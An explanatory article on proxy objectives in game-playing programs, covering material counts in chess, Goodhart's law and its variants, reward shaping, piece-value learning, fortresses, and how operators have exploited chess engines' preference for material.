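# Proxy objectives in game-playing agents: material, territory and score as substitutes for winning

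## What a proxy objective is in a game-playing program

In a game-playing program, a proxy objective is a measurable quantity that the program maximises in place of the result its designer wants. Chess programs count captured pieces, Go programs estimate how much of the board each side controls, and agents in video games collect points or resources. Designers use these quantities because they usually go together with winning, but a program can score well on them and still lose.

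The textbook example is a chess agent that is rewarded for capturing pieces. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a standard introduction to training programs by reward, Sutton and Barto (2018) argue that a chess agent should be rewarded only for winning, and not for subgoals such as taking pieces or controlling the centre of the board. They warn that an agent rewarded for subgoals might learn to capture pieces "even at the cost of losing the game". Such a program would be working correctly, but its designer would have rewarded the wrong thing. This is a thought experiment, and Sutton and Barto describe no actual chess agent that behaved this way.

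### The terms, with chess examples

The *true objective* is the result the designer wants, which in chess is a win. A *proxy* is a measurable signal that correlates with the true objective and that the program optimises in its place. The obvious proxy in chess is *material*, the total value of a player's pieces, usually stated as the difference between the two sides. On the usual scale, a pawn is worth one, a knight or bishop three, a rook five and a queen nine, so a player who has given up a rook for a bishop has a material score of minus two.

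A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its moves. "Always capture the most valuable piece on offer" is a policy, and so is a neural network that assigns a probability to every legal move. Training changes the policy using *reward*, a number that the agent receives after each move. Sutton and Barto give the natural reward for chess as +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. This is a result-only reward. A designer who also gives the agent three points for capturing a knight has added an intermediate reward.

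The agent learns to maximise its *return*, the sum of the rewards over a game:

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

where rₙ is the reward after the last move. Many programs discount later rewards, multiplying each by a further factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the sum becomes r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. Now take two games. In one, the agent captures a single pawn and gives checkmate. In the other it captures a queen, a rook and a pawn, and then walks into checkmate itself. A result-only reward, without discounting, gives returns of +1 and −1. If the designer pays the value of each captured piece and nothing for the result, the returns are 1 and 15, and training pushes the policy towards the lost game.

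A *value function* estimates the return an agent can expect from a position if it keeps following its policy. If the reward depends only on the game's result and there is no discounting, this is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. A position that the agent wins six times in ten, draws twice and loses twice has a value of 0.4. If the reward comes only from captures, the same learning procedure estimates how much material the agent will still take, rather than its chances of winning.

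An *evaluation function* scores a position without playing the game to its end. Counting material is the simplest example. A learned value function can serve as an evaluation function, but a hand-written one need not estimate future reward.

*Search* means looking ahead through possible moves and replies. In the classic procedure, minimax, the program follows each line to some depth, scores the resulting positions with the evaluation function, and passes the scores back towards the present position. It keeps the highest score on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's. A program that counts material and looks one move ahead will take a defended pawn with its queen, for a score of +1. If it looks two moves ahead, it finds the recapture, scores the line at −8 and leaves the pawn alone.

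### Goodhart's law

The general form of the chess warning comes from monetary policy. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". Goodhart (2006) repeated this wording in an article on inflation and the European Central Bank. Most people know a shorter version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which appears in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article about the auditing of British universities.

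*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explicitly distinguishes the law from the familiar advice about spurious correlations. A regularity can be genuine and still depend on the institutions that were in place when the data were collected. Similarly, material in chess predicts the winner in games between players who are trying to win, and who take a piece only when doing so helps them. An agent rewarded for taking pieces plays a different kind of game, which the earlier statistics don't cover.

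*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways in which a metric that can improve a system is used so heavily that further optimisation is useless or harmful. Over-optimisation, in this sense, means pushing a proxy past the point where further gains in it lower the true objective. Before that point the proxy helps. For example, a beginner who starts counting pieces will probably play better chess than one who doesn't.

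In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the true reward. They used small artificial tasks (grids, trees, and environments with randomly generated transitions). They drew pairs of reward functions at random, treated one of each pair as the true reward, and blended in the other to make proxies that were closer to the truth or further from it. Then they optimised each proxy increasingly hard and tracked the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and later fell below its peak. A chess player wouldn't choose proxies at random, so that percentage can't be assumed to hold for captures in chess. But the result fits Goodhart's own wording, "tend to", better than the popular version, which has no such qualification.

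### Why programs use proxies at all

A chess program that relies on search can't avoid this risk by scoring only finished games, because there are too many lines of play to follow to the end. Sutton and Barto estimate that chess has about 35 legal moves per position and about 80 moves per game. Looking four moves ahead therefore means examining about 1.5 million lines of play, and looking from the first move to the last means examining 35⁸⁰, a 124-digit number. So the search stops mid-game, mostly at positions that neither side has won yet, and the program needs a score for each of them. Ideally, the evaluation function predicts, with little computation, what a deeper search would have found.

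Monte Carlo tree search partly avoids the need for a proxy. Go programs adopted it because nobody could write an adequate evaluation function for Go. It plays simulated games from a position to the end and averages their results, which are actual wins and losses. But the moves in these games are usually quick and rough, so the average only estimates what good play would produce.

Rewarding only the result causes different problems for learning. An untrained agent moves more or less at random and receives zeros until the game ends. Against a strong opponent, it may hardly ever win. This is the problem of *sparse reward*, and Sutton and Barto describe agents that wander aimlessly for long periods because of it. Even when the agent wins, it is hard to tell which moves earned the win, a problem researchers call *credit assignment*. The agent may have blundered a rook on move 12 and won anyway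 because its opponent blundered a queen on move 30. The single +1 at the end does not distinguish the agent's blunder from its good moves.

Sutton and Barto's example of a program that learns tic-tac-toe shows how a learner can cope, and also how slow the process can be. The program keeps a table with an estimated chance of winning for every position. Won positions stand at 1, lost and drawn ones at 0, and all others start at 0.5. After each ordinary move the program shifts the estimate for the earlier position s part of the way towards the estimate for the later position s′:

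V(s) ← V(s) + α[V(s′) − V(s)]

Here α is a small step size, say 0.1. The first win raises the value of the last position before the win from 0.5 to 0.55. The position before that stays at 0.5, because its successor was still at 0.5 when the program made the update. It will rise only in a later game that passes through the same positions, so in this simplest version credit travels back one step per game. This is adequate for tic-tac-toe. It would be far too slow for chess, where games last about eighty moves and positions seldom recur, so programs for large games rely on networks that generalise across similar positions and on update rules that carry credit back several moves at once.

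A reward for captures eases both difficulties. Even random players capture things, and the payment comes straight after the capturing move. Sutton and Barto concede that such supplements are tempting, and warn that an agent trained with them may never achieve the overall goal. They would rather put the designer's knowledge into the agent's initial policy or initial value function. The agent then begins with the guess that an extra queen is good, and the results of its games can correct the guess. (Potential-based shaping, an intermediate reward equal to the change in a position's score, turns out to be equivalent to this.)

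How much a learner needs a proxy objective depends on the game. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program by Gerald Tesauro, received a reward only for winning and learned by playing against itself. Its first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves before one side won, as Sutton and Barto put it, "almost by accident". After a few dozen games it was improving rapidly, and after about 300,000 it played roughly as well as the best earlier programs, which had relied on extensive expert knowledge. Backgammon suits this kind of learning because every game ends with a winner, whereas two chess players moving at random can draw and receive a reward of zero.

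Later in the same book, Sutton and Barto discuss experiments in which the best reward for an agent differed from its designer's goal. An agent short of time, computing power or information can sometimes get closer to that goal by pursuing something else. In their example from nature, animals cannot measure the nutritional value of most foods, so they evolved a liking for certain flavours, which works tolerably well until the environment changes. The advice to reward only winning is therefore a sound default for chess, but it has exceptions for learners with tight limits on these resources.

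### Where a proxy can sit

A count of pieces can be part of the evaluation a program uses in search, part of the reward used to train it, or a goal that the trained agent has learned by itself. The same bad move needs a different fix in each case.

Suppose the material count is part of the evaluation, and the program captures a rook because the checkmate this allows lies one move beyond its search depth. The program still treats checkmate as decisive whenever the search reaches it, so the designer can help by deepening the search or improving the formula, without any retraining.

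If the training reward uses the same count, the policy learns to pursue the count instead of winning. Removing the reward afterwards doesn't change the policy until the agent is retrained. Searching deeper doesn't help either if the search relies on a value function trained on the same reward, because that function also predicts captures. Karwowski and colleagues regard some mismatch of this kind as normal in reinforcement learning. They argue that for complex tasks, it is often better to think of the reward as a proxy for the true objective than as its definition.

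A term in a program's evaluation function can also act as its reward. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which he began in the 1950s, chose moves by minimax search and learned by adjusting its evaluation of each position towards the score from a search at a later position. It had no explicit reward for winning. Instead, Samuel fixed a large weight on piece advantage, with extra credit for kings, and let the program adjust the other weights. Sutton and Barto conclude that the program's goal was in effect to improve its piece advantage, which in checkers is highly correlated with winning. During long runs of self-play the program sometimes got worse, and Samuel had to set its largest weight back to zero. He thought this moved the program out of a local optimum. Sutton and Barto suggest another possibility, that the evaluations had become consistent with one another but "had little to do with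 winning or losing".

An agent might also learn a proxy that nobody wrote down. Suppose a chess agent is rewarded only for the result and trained in games where the side with more material nearly always wins. It could end up pursuing material for its own sake. During training it would look just like an agent that pursues wins, since both would take pieces and win. The two would behave differently only in unusual positions, such as those where giving up the queen forces checkmate. A designer can read a reward or a hand-written evaluation in the source code, but has to infer a learned goal from the agent's behaviour or the inside of its network. Samuel's drifting evaluations are close to an early example, but he had included the weight on piece advantage himself. A single bad move is not enough to establish such a goal, because an agent that declines a winning queen sacrifice may be pursuing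 material or may have misjudged the attack.

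## Why material and territory predict the winner

In most chess games, the side with more material wins, so an agent that learns only from results can come to pursue material. In other games, the side with more land, troops or money also tends to win. How well such a lead predicts the winner, and why, varies a good deal.

### Shannon's evaluation formula

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, gave a simple evaluation function that most later chess programs resemble. Claude Shannon, an American mathematician, started from what a perfect function would look like. It would need only three values, for won, drawn and lost positions. Such functions exist for some simple games, but he thought that chess would probably never have one. His approximation was:

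f = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

Each Δ is White's count minus Black's, and K, Q, R, B, N and P are kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I count three kinds of weak pawn: doubled (two on the same file), backward (behind its neighbours, which can't protect it) and isolated (no friendly pawn on the files beside it). M is *mobility*, the number of legal moves. The king's weight of 200 is larger than everything else combined, so no gain of material can make up for losing the king.

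Suppose White has a queen, a rook, two bishops and six pawns, and Black has a queen, two rooks, a bishop and five pawns. White is down a rook but up a bishop and a pawn, so the material terms come to −5 + 3 + 1 = −1. Three of Black's pawns are isolated and none of White's are weak, which adds 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. White has 38 legal moves to Black's 30, which adds 0.8. The total is +1.3, so the full formula favors White even though Black is ahead on material.

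The 0.5 and 0.1 were Shannon's own rough estimates. He wrote that the side with more material has the better position "other things being equal (!)", and that such rules have only "a kind of statistical validity". He also restricted the formula to quiet positions, because halfway through an exchange of queens one side is nine points ahead for a single move, and that lead does not help predict the winner.

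Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, evaluated positions using a weighted sum of their features. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) interprets that sum as a measure of the probability of winning, or of something that rises and falls with it.

A chess program that only counts pieces and looks ahead can play at a respectable amateur level. In *Learning to Play Chess Using Temporal Differences*, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver (2000) ran a version of their program KnightCap with every weight except the piece values set to zero. It reached a rating of about 1650 on an internet chess server. It made no short-term tactical errors, but was "positionally completely ignorant". After 308 games in which it learned its other weights, its rating was 2150, human master level, so the rest of the evaluation was worth about 500 rating points.

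### From a material lead to an expected score

A player's *expected score* counts a win as 1 and a draw as a half. For a lead of m pawns, a common estimate is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−m/4))

This is a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that passes through 50% when material is level and flattens towards 0% and 100%. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Pawn Advantage, Win Percentage, and Elo*, the constant 4 comes from Sune Fischer and Pradu Kannan, who fitted the curve to 405,460 computer games in 2007. They recorded a position only after five *plies* (single moves by one side) without a capture, which leaves out many unfinished exchanges.

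In the forum post *Pawn Advantage, Win Percentage, and Elo*, Hair checked the curve against 343,789 games between strong programs. The opponents in each game had Elo ratings within 50 points of each other; the difference between two Elo ratings gives the expected result. A lead counted only if it lasted at least six plies. The curve fit the games very closely. For a two-pawn lead, it predicts a win percentage of 76%, and the actual figure was 77.3%.

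The Elo formula is the same curve with 400 in place of 4, so a one-pawn lead is worth about as much as a 100-point rating advantage. Hair also fitted a second database that included weaker programs, which required a curve 1.158 times as steep. Both curves appear below.

| Lead in pawns | Expected score, programs rated above 2700 | Expected score, programs of all strengths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 66% |
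| 3 | 85% | 88% |
| 5 | 95% | 97% |

These are averages over every kind of position in which the lead occurred. The constant is also less precise than the close fit suggests. The same curve fitted both Fischer and Kannan's data and Hair's, even though Fischer and Kannan had counted a knight as 4 pawns and a queen as 12, while Hair used the textbook values of 3 and 9. Hair could not explain why.

### The players' strength and the stage of the game

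Hair noticed that the weaker programs drew less often, which helps explain their steeper curve. *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, a post on the Lichess website's blog, suggests the opposite pattern for human players. It argues that the site's curve, which is based on players rated 2300, underestimates how often grandmasters win from a given advantage. The two findings are hard to compare because the Lichess curve uses a chess engine's evaluation of the whole position, while Hair's uses a count of pieces. Stronger players may well be better both at winning with an advantage and at saving a draw without one.

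*CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Tuesday* (2025), a set of University at Buffalo course notes, gives the curve for over 100,000 engine-evaluated positions from games between players rated about 2000. It levels off at about 2.5% and 97.5% instead of 0 and 100%, so players in hopeless positions still won about one game in 40, drew about one in 20, or had an equivalent mix of wins and draws. The notes describe the dependence on rating as inconvenient, because the same evaluation corresponds to different winning chances for different players. AlphaZero, which learned chess from the results of its own games, avoids converting evaluations by estimating the expected score directly.

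How well material predicts the winner depends at least as much on the stage of the game. In *Determining Chess Piece Values Using Machine Learning*, Gupta, Gupta and Grattoni used the differences in the number of each type of piece to predict the winner in a set of 553,631 Lichess games, excluding draws. Their predictions were right 89% of the time from the final position but only 63% from the position halfway through, where guessing would give about 50%. The 89% somewhat overstates material's predictive value, since players tend to resign after losing pieces, and by then the count mostly reflects a defeat that has already been decided.

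Hair found something similar among programs. In the database with weaker engines, a one-pawn lead scored about 63.5% overall but only 55.4% between moves 13 and 25. He attributed this to the programs' prepared openings, which often give up a pawn early in return for better-placed pieces.

### Piece values from results alone

Shannon took his piece weights from the maxims of chess players. A program can also learn them from game results, without anyone telling it that a queen is worth more than a pawn. Don Beal and Martin Smith did this in London in the 1990s, and Smith (2000) describes the experiments in *Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains*.

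Their program knew the rules and started with all five piece values at 1. It played against itself, searching four plies ahead and choosing at random between moves with equal scores. Each search ended in a material score v, the total for one side's pieces minus the other's. The program turned this into a predicted chance of winning:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−v))

At the end of each game, the program compared every prediction with the later ones and with the result, then adjusted the piece values to make the earlier predictions more accurate. This is *temporal-difference learning*, the same idea as in Sutton and Barto's tic-tac-toe program, but here one adjustment changes the score of every position that contains the piece. At the start, the program predicted that a side one queen ahead would win with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. The side with the extra queen won far more often than that, so the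 queen's value rose. In the first run it ended at 6.61, which predicts a win 99.9% of the time. The pawn's value fell to 0.60, which predicts a win 65% of the time.

That 65% is close to the 64% on Hair's curve, but the agreement may be partly luck, because Beal and Smith's program was much weaker.

The experiment consisted of five runs of 10,000 games each. The ranking of the pieces by value settled within a few hundred games, and the five runs ended with similar values. The table gives these values with the pawn set to 1, along with those from a later set of runs, in which the program also learned a bonus for each piece on each square, and those implied by Gupta and colleagues' predictions from human games.

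| Where the values come from | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Smith: self-play, pieces only | 2.7 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 11.5 |
| Smith: self-play, with bonuses for squares | 2.7 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 9.4 |
| Gupta and colleagues: halfway through human games | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Gupta and colleagues: end of human games | 2.1 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 6.2 |

Smith tested the pieces-only values in matches of 2,000 games between two copies of the program, one using the learned values and the other the textbook ones. The learned values scored 58% or 59% in each match. The queen's learned value of eleven and a half pawns doesn't hold in general, because the program had no other knowledge of chess. It fell to 9.4 once the program could also give credit for a good square. The values from human games were lower for every piece relative to the pawn. Gupta and colleagues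 suggest that a player who is a queen down in a real game has usually received something in return, and that pawns become more important as the game goes on.

Every row has the same order, though, and nobody supplied that order to the learning programs. The method also worked for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess with no agreed piece values.

Material predicts the winner only when the players are good enough to use it. When Smith's program chose its moves entirely at random, it learned no useful values from 10,000 games. With only a very shallow search, it learned slowly and erratically. Smith's explanation was that the side that got ahead then played too badly to turn its lead into a win.

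### What a lead does

Even exchanges favour the side that is ahead. Suppose White has a queen, a rook, a knight and three pawns, worth 20 points in total, and Black has the same without the knight, worth 17. If they exchange queens and rooks, White has 6 points left and Black has 3. The material part of Shannon's formula still gives White a lead of 3, but White now has twice as much material as Black. This is one reason the same lead predicts the winner better late in the game.

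A side that is ahead in material can trade too much. If the pawns are exchanged as well, White has a king and a knight against a king, and checkmate is impossible. Smith's program scored that ending as a draw. It also scored a king and two knights against a king as a draw, although one side is six points ahead.

More pieces also tend to mean more legal moves, and having many moves goes with a good position even when the program can't tell which moves are good. Beal and Smith showed this in an experiment that Smith reprints. Two programs searched to the same depth and recognised checkmate. One gave a random score to each position at the end of its search that wasn't checkmate. The other scored all of these positions zero, so it usually chose its move at random. The two were equal at a depth of one ply, but at five plies the program with random scores won all 200 games.

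Random evaluations work because search picks the highest number available. If the evaluations are random numbers between 0 and 1, the highest of three averages 0.75 and the highest of thirty averages about 0.97. So the search leads towards positions where the program has many moves to choose from and its opponent has few. Since the program won by doing this, such positions must usually be good. Beal and Smith expected the same to hold in most games.

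In many strategy games a lead also grows by itself. Generals.io is an online game played on a grid, in which each player tries to capture the other's base, called a general. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, set out its rules for army growth:

- A general produces one unit every other turn, and so does each castle that a player owns.
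- Every 50 turns, each ordinary cell that a player owns gains one unit.

Taking an empty cell uses one unit, which must stay there to hold it. Suppose two players own 15 and 10 ordinary cells when the 50-turn bonus arrives. They receive 15 and 10 units, and each general produces another 25 before the next bonus. If both players use all these units to take empty cells, and no units lose time travelling, they will own 55 and 45 cells. The lead has doubled from 5 cells to 10, so the next bonus will give the leader 10 more units than the opponent. Straka and colleagues describe small early mistakes that cascade in this way until they decide the game.

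The current size of an army can be misleading when a player captures a castle. A neutral castle holds 40 to 50 units, and the player loses as many in capturing it. The castle then produces one unit every other turn, so it takes 80 to 100 turns to replace them. Until then the player has a smaller army and is easier to attack, although capturing the castle may be what wins the game. Territory can be misleading too, because a player who expands too far has an army too thin to stop a concentrated attack.

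### Skill and compensation as confounders

Strong players take more pieces than weak ones and also win more games, so some of the link between material and winning could come from skill rather than from the pieces themselves. *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines* (2016) found that a player rated 100 points above the opponent wins 70% of the games that aren't drawn. Suppose this player is also ahead on material at the halfway point in 80% of those games, and the extra material has no effect on the result. The side that is ahead would still win 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of them.

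That is close to the 63% that Gupta and colleagues got from halfway positions. Their prediction did not account for ratings, and the players in the sample games they print were 117 to 358 rating points apart. So we can't tell from their figure how much of the prediction comes from the material itself. Hair's games are better evidence because the opponents in them were evenly matched.

The cleanest test is to remove a pawn before the game starts and let a program play against itself, so that both sides have the same skill. In a reply to Hair, the programmer H. G. Muller reported that the side with the extra pawn scored about 68% in such games, somewhat more than in Hair's data. He thought self-play might exaggerate the effect. But he pointed out that programs don't give up material for nothing, so in ordinary games the side that is behind often has some compensation. A contributor to another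 forum thread, *Winning percentage and centipawns*, makes the same point about grandmasters.

In records of ordinary games, differences in skill can make a lead look more valuable than it is, and compensation can make it look less valuable. But the games at pawn odds leave little doubt that an extra pawn helps cause the win.

### Weak prediction in StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, players mine resources, build armies and fight over a map, seeing only the parts near their own units. A neural network was trained to predict the winner from 800,000 recorded games between people, from casual players to professionals. Its input was a single moment of the game as one player saw it, including the screen, the small overview map and statistics such as the minerals collected. Its predictions were no better than chance in the first two minutes, but by the fifteenth minute 65% of them were correct.

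The network had no memory of earlier moments and couldn't see a hidden enemy army, so it might rate a position as strong when the opponent had already built the right units to destroy it. The games also came from a ranking system that matches players of similar skill, which removes most of the skill differences that would have made the winner easier to predict. The 65% figure is therefore a poor measure of how much resources matter in StarCraft II. It does show how little a player's visible position reveals about the result, even to a network given the map and armies as well as the resource counts. Professional commentators, who can see the whole map, also often pick the wrong winner.

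### Discs and mobility in Othello

Material is not part of the winning condition in chess. In Go, the area a player controls counts toward the final score, and in Othello the number of discs at the end alone decides the result. Even so, an early lead in discs is a poor predictor of who will win at Othello.

Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a straight line of opposing discs between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player who can't do this must pass. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

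A lead can therefore vanish in one move. If a row has one black disc, then three white discs, then an empty square, White leads that row by three to one. When Black plays on the empty square, the three white discs turn black, and Black leads by five to nil. Only some discs are safe from this. A disc in a corner can never change colour, because there is no square beyond it from which to trap it.

Mobility is the other reason. As in Shannon's formula, it means the number of legal moves, and every legal move in Othello must trap opposing discs. When most of the discs are black, Black has few discs to trap and White has many. Black may then run out of safe moves and have to play next to an empty corner, which often lets White take the corner and extend along the edges with discs that Black can never flip. Experienced players therefore often try to keep their disc count low until late in the game.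 A program that took as many discs as possible from the first move would reduce its own mobility.

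## Four ways the prediction fails when an agent acts on it

In Othello, an early disc lead predicts the winner poorly even before a program tries to maximise it. Material in chess predicts the winner well, yet a program that pursues it can still throw away wins. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways in which a useful proxy can fail once someone optimises it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The scheme comes from Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*. Neither work uses examples from board games, so applying the scheme to chess takes some judgement. The calculation with 20 moves and the offered pawn are invented, while the fortresses and the games against computers come from real play.

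### Choosing among noisy scores

Regressional failure happens whenever a proxy is inexact. An agent that picks the option with the highest proxy value selects partly for the true goal and partly for errors in the proxy.

Suppose a program is choosing among 20 moves. Each move has a true value V and a material score M = V + E, where E is an error unrelated to V. Across the moves, V and E each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The program plays the move with the highest M.

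The variance of M is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen move scores about 1.87 × 1.41 = 2.64. Since V and E have equal variance, half of that score is error on average, and the move's true value is about 1.32. The best of the 20 moves has an average value of 1.87, so the program loses an average of 0.55 by choosing with the inexact score.

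But a move chosen at random would be worth 0, so the score is still a great help. Choosing from more candidates increases both the chosen move's true value and the overestimate, which decision theorists call the optimiser's curse. With 200 candidates, the chosen move would score about 3.88 and be worth about 1.94. A move that scores M is worth M/2 on average, so the highest-scoring move also has the highest expected value. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an online article about AI alignment, credits Garrabrant with the observation that picking the highest proxy is still the best strategy when the proxy and the goal jointly follow a normal distribution.

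*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to Garrabrant's post, objects that regressional failure isn't Goodhart's law, because the measure was imperfect before anyone optimised it and is no worse as a guide at the top of the range. The objection seems right for the 20 moves. The program wastes some effort on errors, but it never reaches a point where a higher score means a worse move, so there is no over-optimisation.

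However, the conclusion depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves results for several distributions and distinguishes a weak version of the law, in which optimising the measure further is useless, from a strong version, in which it does harm. Normal errors like those of the 20 moves produce only a very weak effect. The strong version appears when the true value has an upper limit and the errors follow a power law, a distribution in which very large values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. As the measure rises, the expected true value first rises and then falls sharply. An extremely high score must then consist almost entirely of error, because the true value can't go that high, so the options with the highest scores are hardly better than average.

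Even a close correlation between the measure and the goal gives limited protection against these errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang roughly estimate that at a correlation of 0.99, selecting more narrowly than the top 14% can already be counterproductive.

A material count is roughly right for most moves, but for a few its error is as large as the difference between winning and losing, as when a program wins a rook but allows checkmate. The errors therefore don't look much like a bell curve, though they can't follow a power law exactly because the material on the board is limited.

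### Fortresses

Extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes the proxy into situations unlike those in which people observed its link with the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The rule linking the proxy to the goal may be a simplification that is accurate enough in ordinary cases, or the relationship itself may change, as the one between height and wind speed does above a certain layer of the atmosphere.

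A well-known example in chess is the *fortress*, a position where one side is far behind in material but the other cannot break through. At a junior tournament in 1970, Laszlo Hazai was losing to Arshak Petrosian and moved his queen to a square where a knight could take it. Petrosian took it, and Hazai recaptured with a pawn. The remaining pawns soon locked together, leaving Petrosian's queen no way in, and the players agreed to a draw.

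Guid and Bratko (2012), in *Detecting Fortresses in Chess*, gave a position to the leading chess programs of the time, and all of them took the black queen. The capture leaves White with a queen against a bishop, a lead of about six points. On the logistic curve that Hair checked against computer games, that lead corresponds to an expected score of 97%, but against good defence the game is a draw, which scores 50%. White could have won instead by leaving the black queen alone and bringing the king and knight round to win a pawn.

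The example doesn't fit the definition perfectly. A six-point lead isn't extreme in chess, and the position is unusual because its pawns are locked. In most positions an extra queen can attack something, but here it can't reach any target, much as minerals are no use to a StarCraft II player who never spends them. Fortresses are also so rare that they barely weaken the overall link between material and winning. *Goodhart Taxonomy* makes the same point about extreme values in general, which are rare enough that the proxy can fail at all of them without disturbing the correlation.

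Guid and Bratko proposed a way to detect fortresses with an ordinary chess program. In a winning position, the evaluation should rise with search depth as the program finds progress towards the win, but in a fortress there is no progress to find. After the capture of Hazai's queen, the program Rybka put White's advantage between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns at every depth from 2 to 20 plies. Guid and Bratko then used Rybka and another leading program, Houdini, to analyse 12 known fortresses from an endgame manual by the Russian trainer Mark Dvoretsky. In all 12, both programs' evaluations practically stopped changing beyond a certain depth.

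Since every position in this test was a fortress, it can't tell us how often the method would raise a false alarm. Two other examples in the paper suggest that it sometimes would:

- In one endgame, Rybka's evaluations of its preferred moves stayed level up to 20 plies, but White could win by sacrificing two pawns. On its normal settings, Rybka did not recommend the first sacrifice even at 30 plies. It chose the move at 17 plies when Guid and Bratko made it calculate an exact score for every legal move, which takes much longer.
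- An older version of Rybka gave every won position with a king and rook against a king the same score, 4.92, when it searched four plies or deeper. It could not tell which of these positions were closer to checkmate. In 100 games from positions where mate was 16 moves away, a ten-ply search failed to win 19 times.

Guid and Bratko's remedy for the pawn example is to examine all the moves once the evaluation has levelled off and look for one whose score rises with search depth, even if it starts lower. They recommended the method mainly for correspondence chess, where a human has time to work with the program, and left a larger test to future work.

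Much stronger programs still have trouble with fortresses, even though their evaluations consider far more than material. *Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) describes an April 2025 game between Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on the ideas behind AlphaZero. Stockfish rated its position as a practically certain win, but Leela gave up its queen to set up a fortress and drew after 132 moves. Stockfish still won the match, so misjudging fortresses need not hurt a program's overall results much.

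### Taking an offered pawn

In the causal variant, the proxy and the goal are correlated because the goal causes the proxy, or because something else causes both. An agent that raises the proxy in some other way does not bring the goal any closer. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades. Grades normally reflect learning, but the students learn nothing from the change.

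Suppose Black deliberately leaves a pawn undefended in a chess game and White takes it. In recorded games, a player who is a pawn ahead has often won it by outplaying the opponent, and so also tends to have better-placed pieces and more skill. White now has the extra pawn but not necessarily either of those advantages. *Goodhart Taxonomy* identifies this kind of failure by checking whether it disappears when we select a case where the proxy is already high, such as a recorded game in which White is a pawn up, instead of acting to raise the proxy.

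Chess is a mixed case. An extra pawn does help to cause a win, as Muller's games at pawn odds showed, but in those games the pawn was missing from the start, so neither side had to use a move to capture it. Capturing an offered pawn takes at least one move, and the capturing piece may need more to get back into play.

Hair found that early one-pawn leads, many of them from prepared openings, scored worse than one-pawn leads overall, which gives some idea of the difference. A program that relied on his overall figure would overestimate the value of such a pawn. Preferring the extra pawn would still be right on average, since even the early leads scored more than half the points. Taking the pawn does harm only when the opponent's compensation is worth more.

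Garrabrant had difficulty finding examples of causal failure. Most of those he thought of, such as eating caviar to become rich, sounded silly to him, and he had no good example from AI. The closest example in chess may be taking an offered pawn, but that usually involves an opponent with its own plans.

### Gambits and materialistic programs

Adversarial failure requires another agent with a different goal, who can exploit the first agent's reliance on a proxy. In chess, the opponent is always such an agent, because they want the opposite result.

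Human players have long used this against each other. A *gambit* is an opening in which a player offers material, usually a pawn, in return for quicker development or an attack. A *poisoned pawn* is one that leaves a player worse off for taking it, for instance because the opponent can then trap the queen that captured it. In the old trap known as Légal's mate, White lets a black bishop capture the queen, gives check with a bishop, and after Black's only legal reply gives checkmate with a knight. In the usual version, Black is seven points ahead in material when the game ends. A program that counts material and looks one ply ahead would take the queen, but one that looks four plies ahead would find the checkmate and decline.

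Minimax search allows for a hostile opponent, but if it scores positions by material, it prepares the program for an opponent who wants material. An opponent who wants to win can look for positions where more material means a worse result for the program, as long as the consequences lie beyond the program's search depth.

A human operator did almost exactly this in a match between the programs Rybka and Zappa during the 2007 World Championship in Mexico, according to Doggers's eyewitness report, *What a way to win*. In the fourth game, Rybka was ahead on material but Zappa had a fortress. Around move 100, Rybka's operator offered a draw. Zappa's operator refused, although Zappa had no winning chances. He knew that the game would soon be drawn under the 50-move rule, which applies when 50 moves pass without a capture or a pawn move, and that Rybka would give up a pawn to prevent this.

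The refusal worked because Rybka's evaluation counted a material lead that had become useless. Suppose the program rated its position at +1.5 and a draw at 0. If giving up a pawn restarts the 50-move count and leaves an evaluation of +0.5, the sacrifice looks better than the draw. But the position was already worth no more than a draw, and the sacrifice could only make it worse. Zappa won this fourth game, and the match by 5½ to 4½. A draw in the game would have tied the match.

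*Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess* describes a similar game from 2008. Nakamura, an American grandmaster, led Rybka to close the position until neither side could make progress, then gave up both his rooks. Rybka took them and was far ahead on material, but could not break through. As a draw under the 50-move rule approached, it avoided the draw by opening the position with a pawn move, which was a serious mistake. Nakamura eventually broke through, promoted several pawns to bishops, and gave checkmate after 271 moves.

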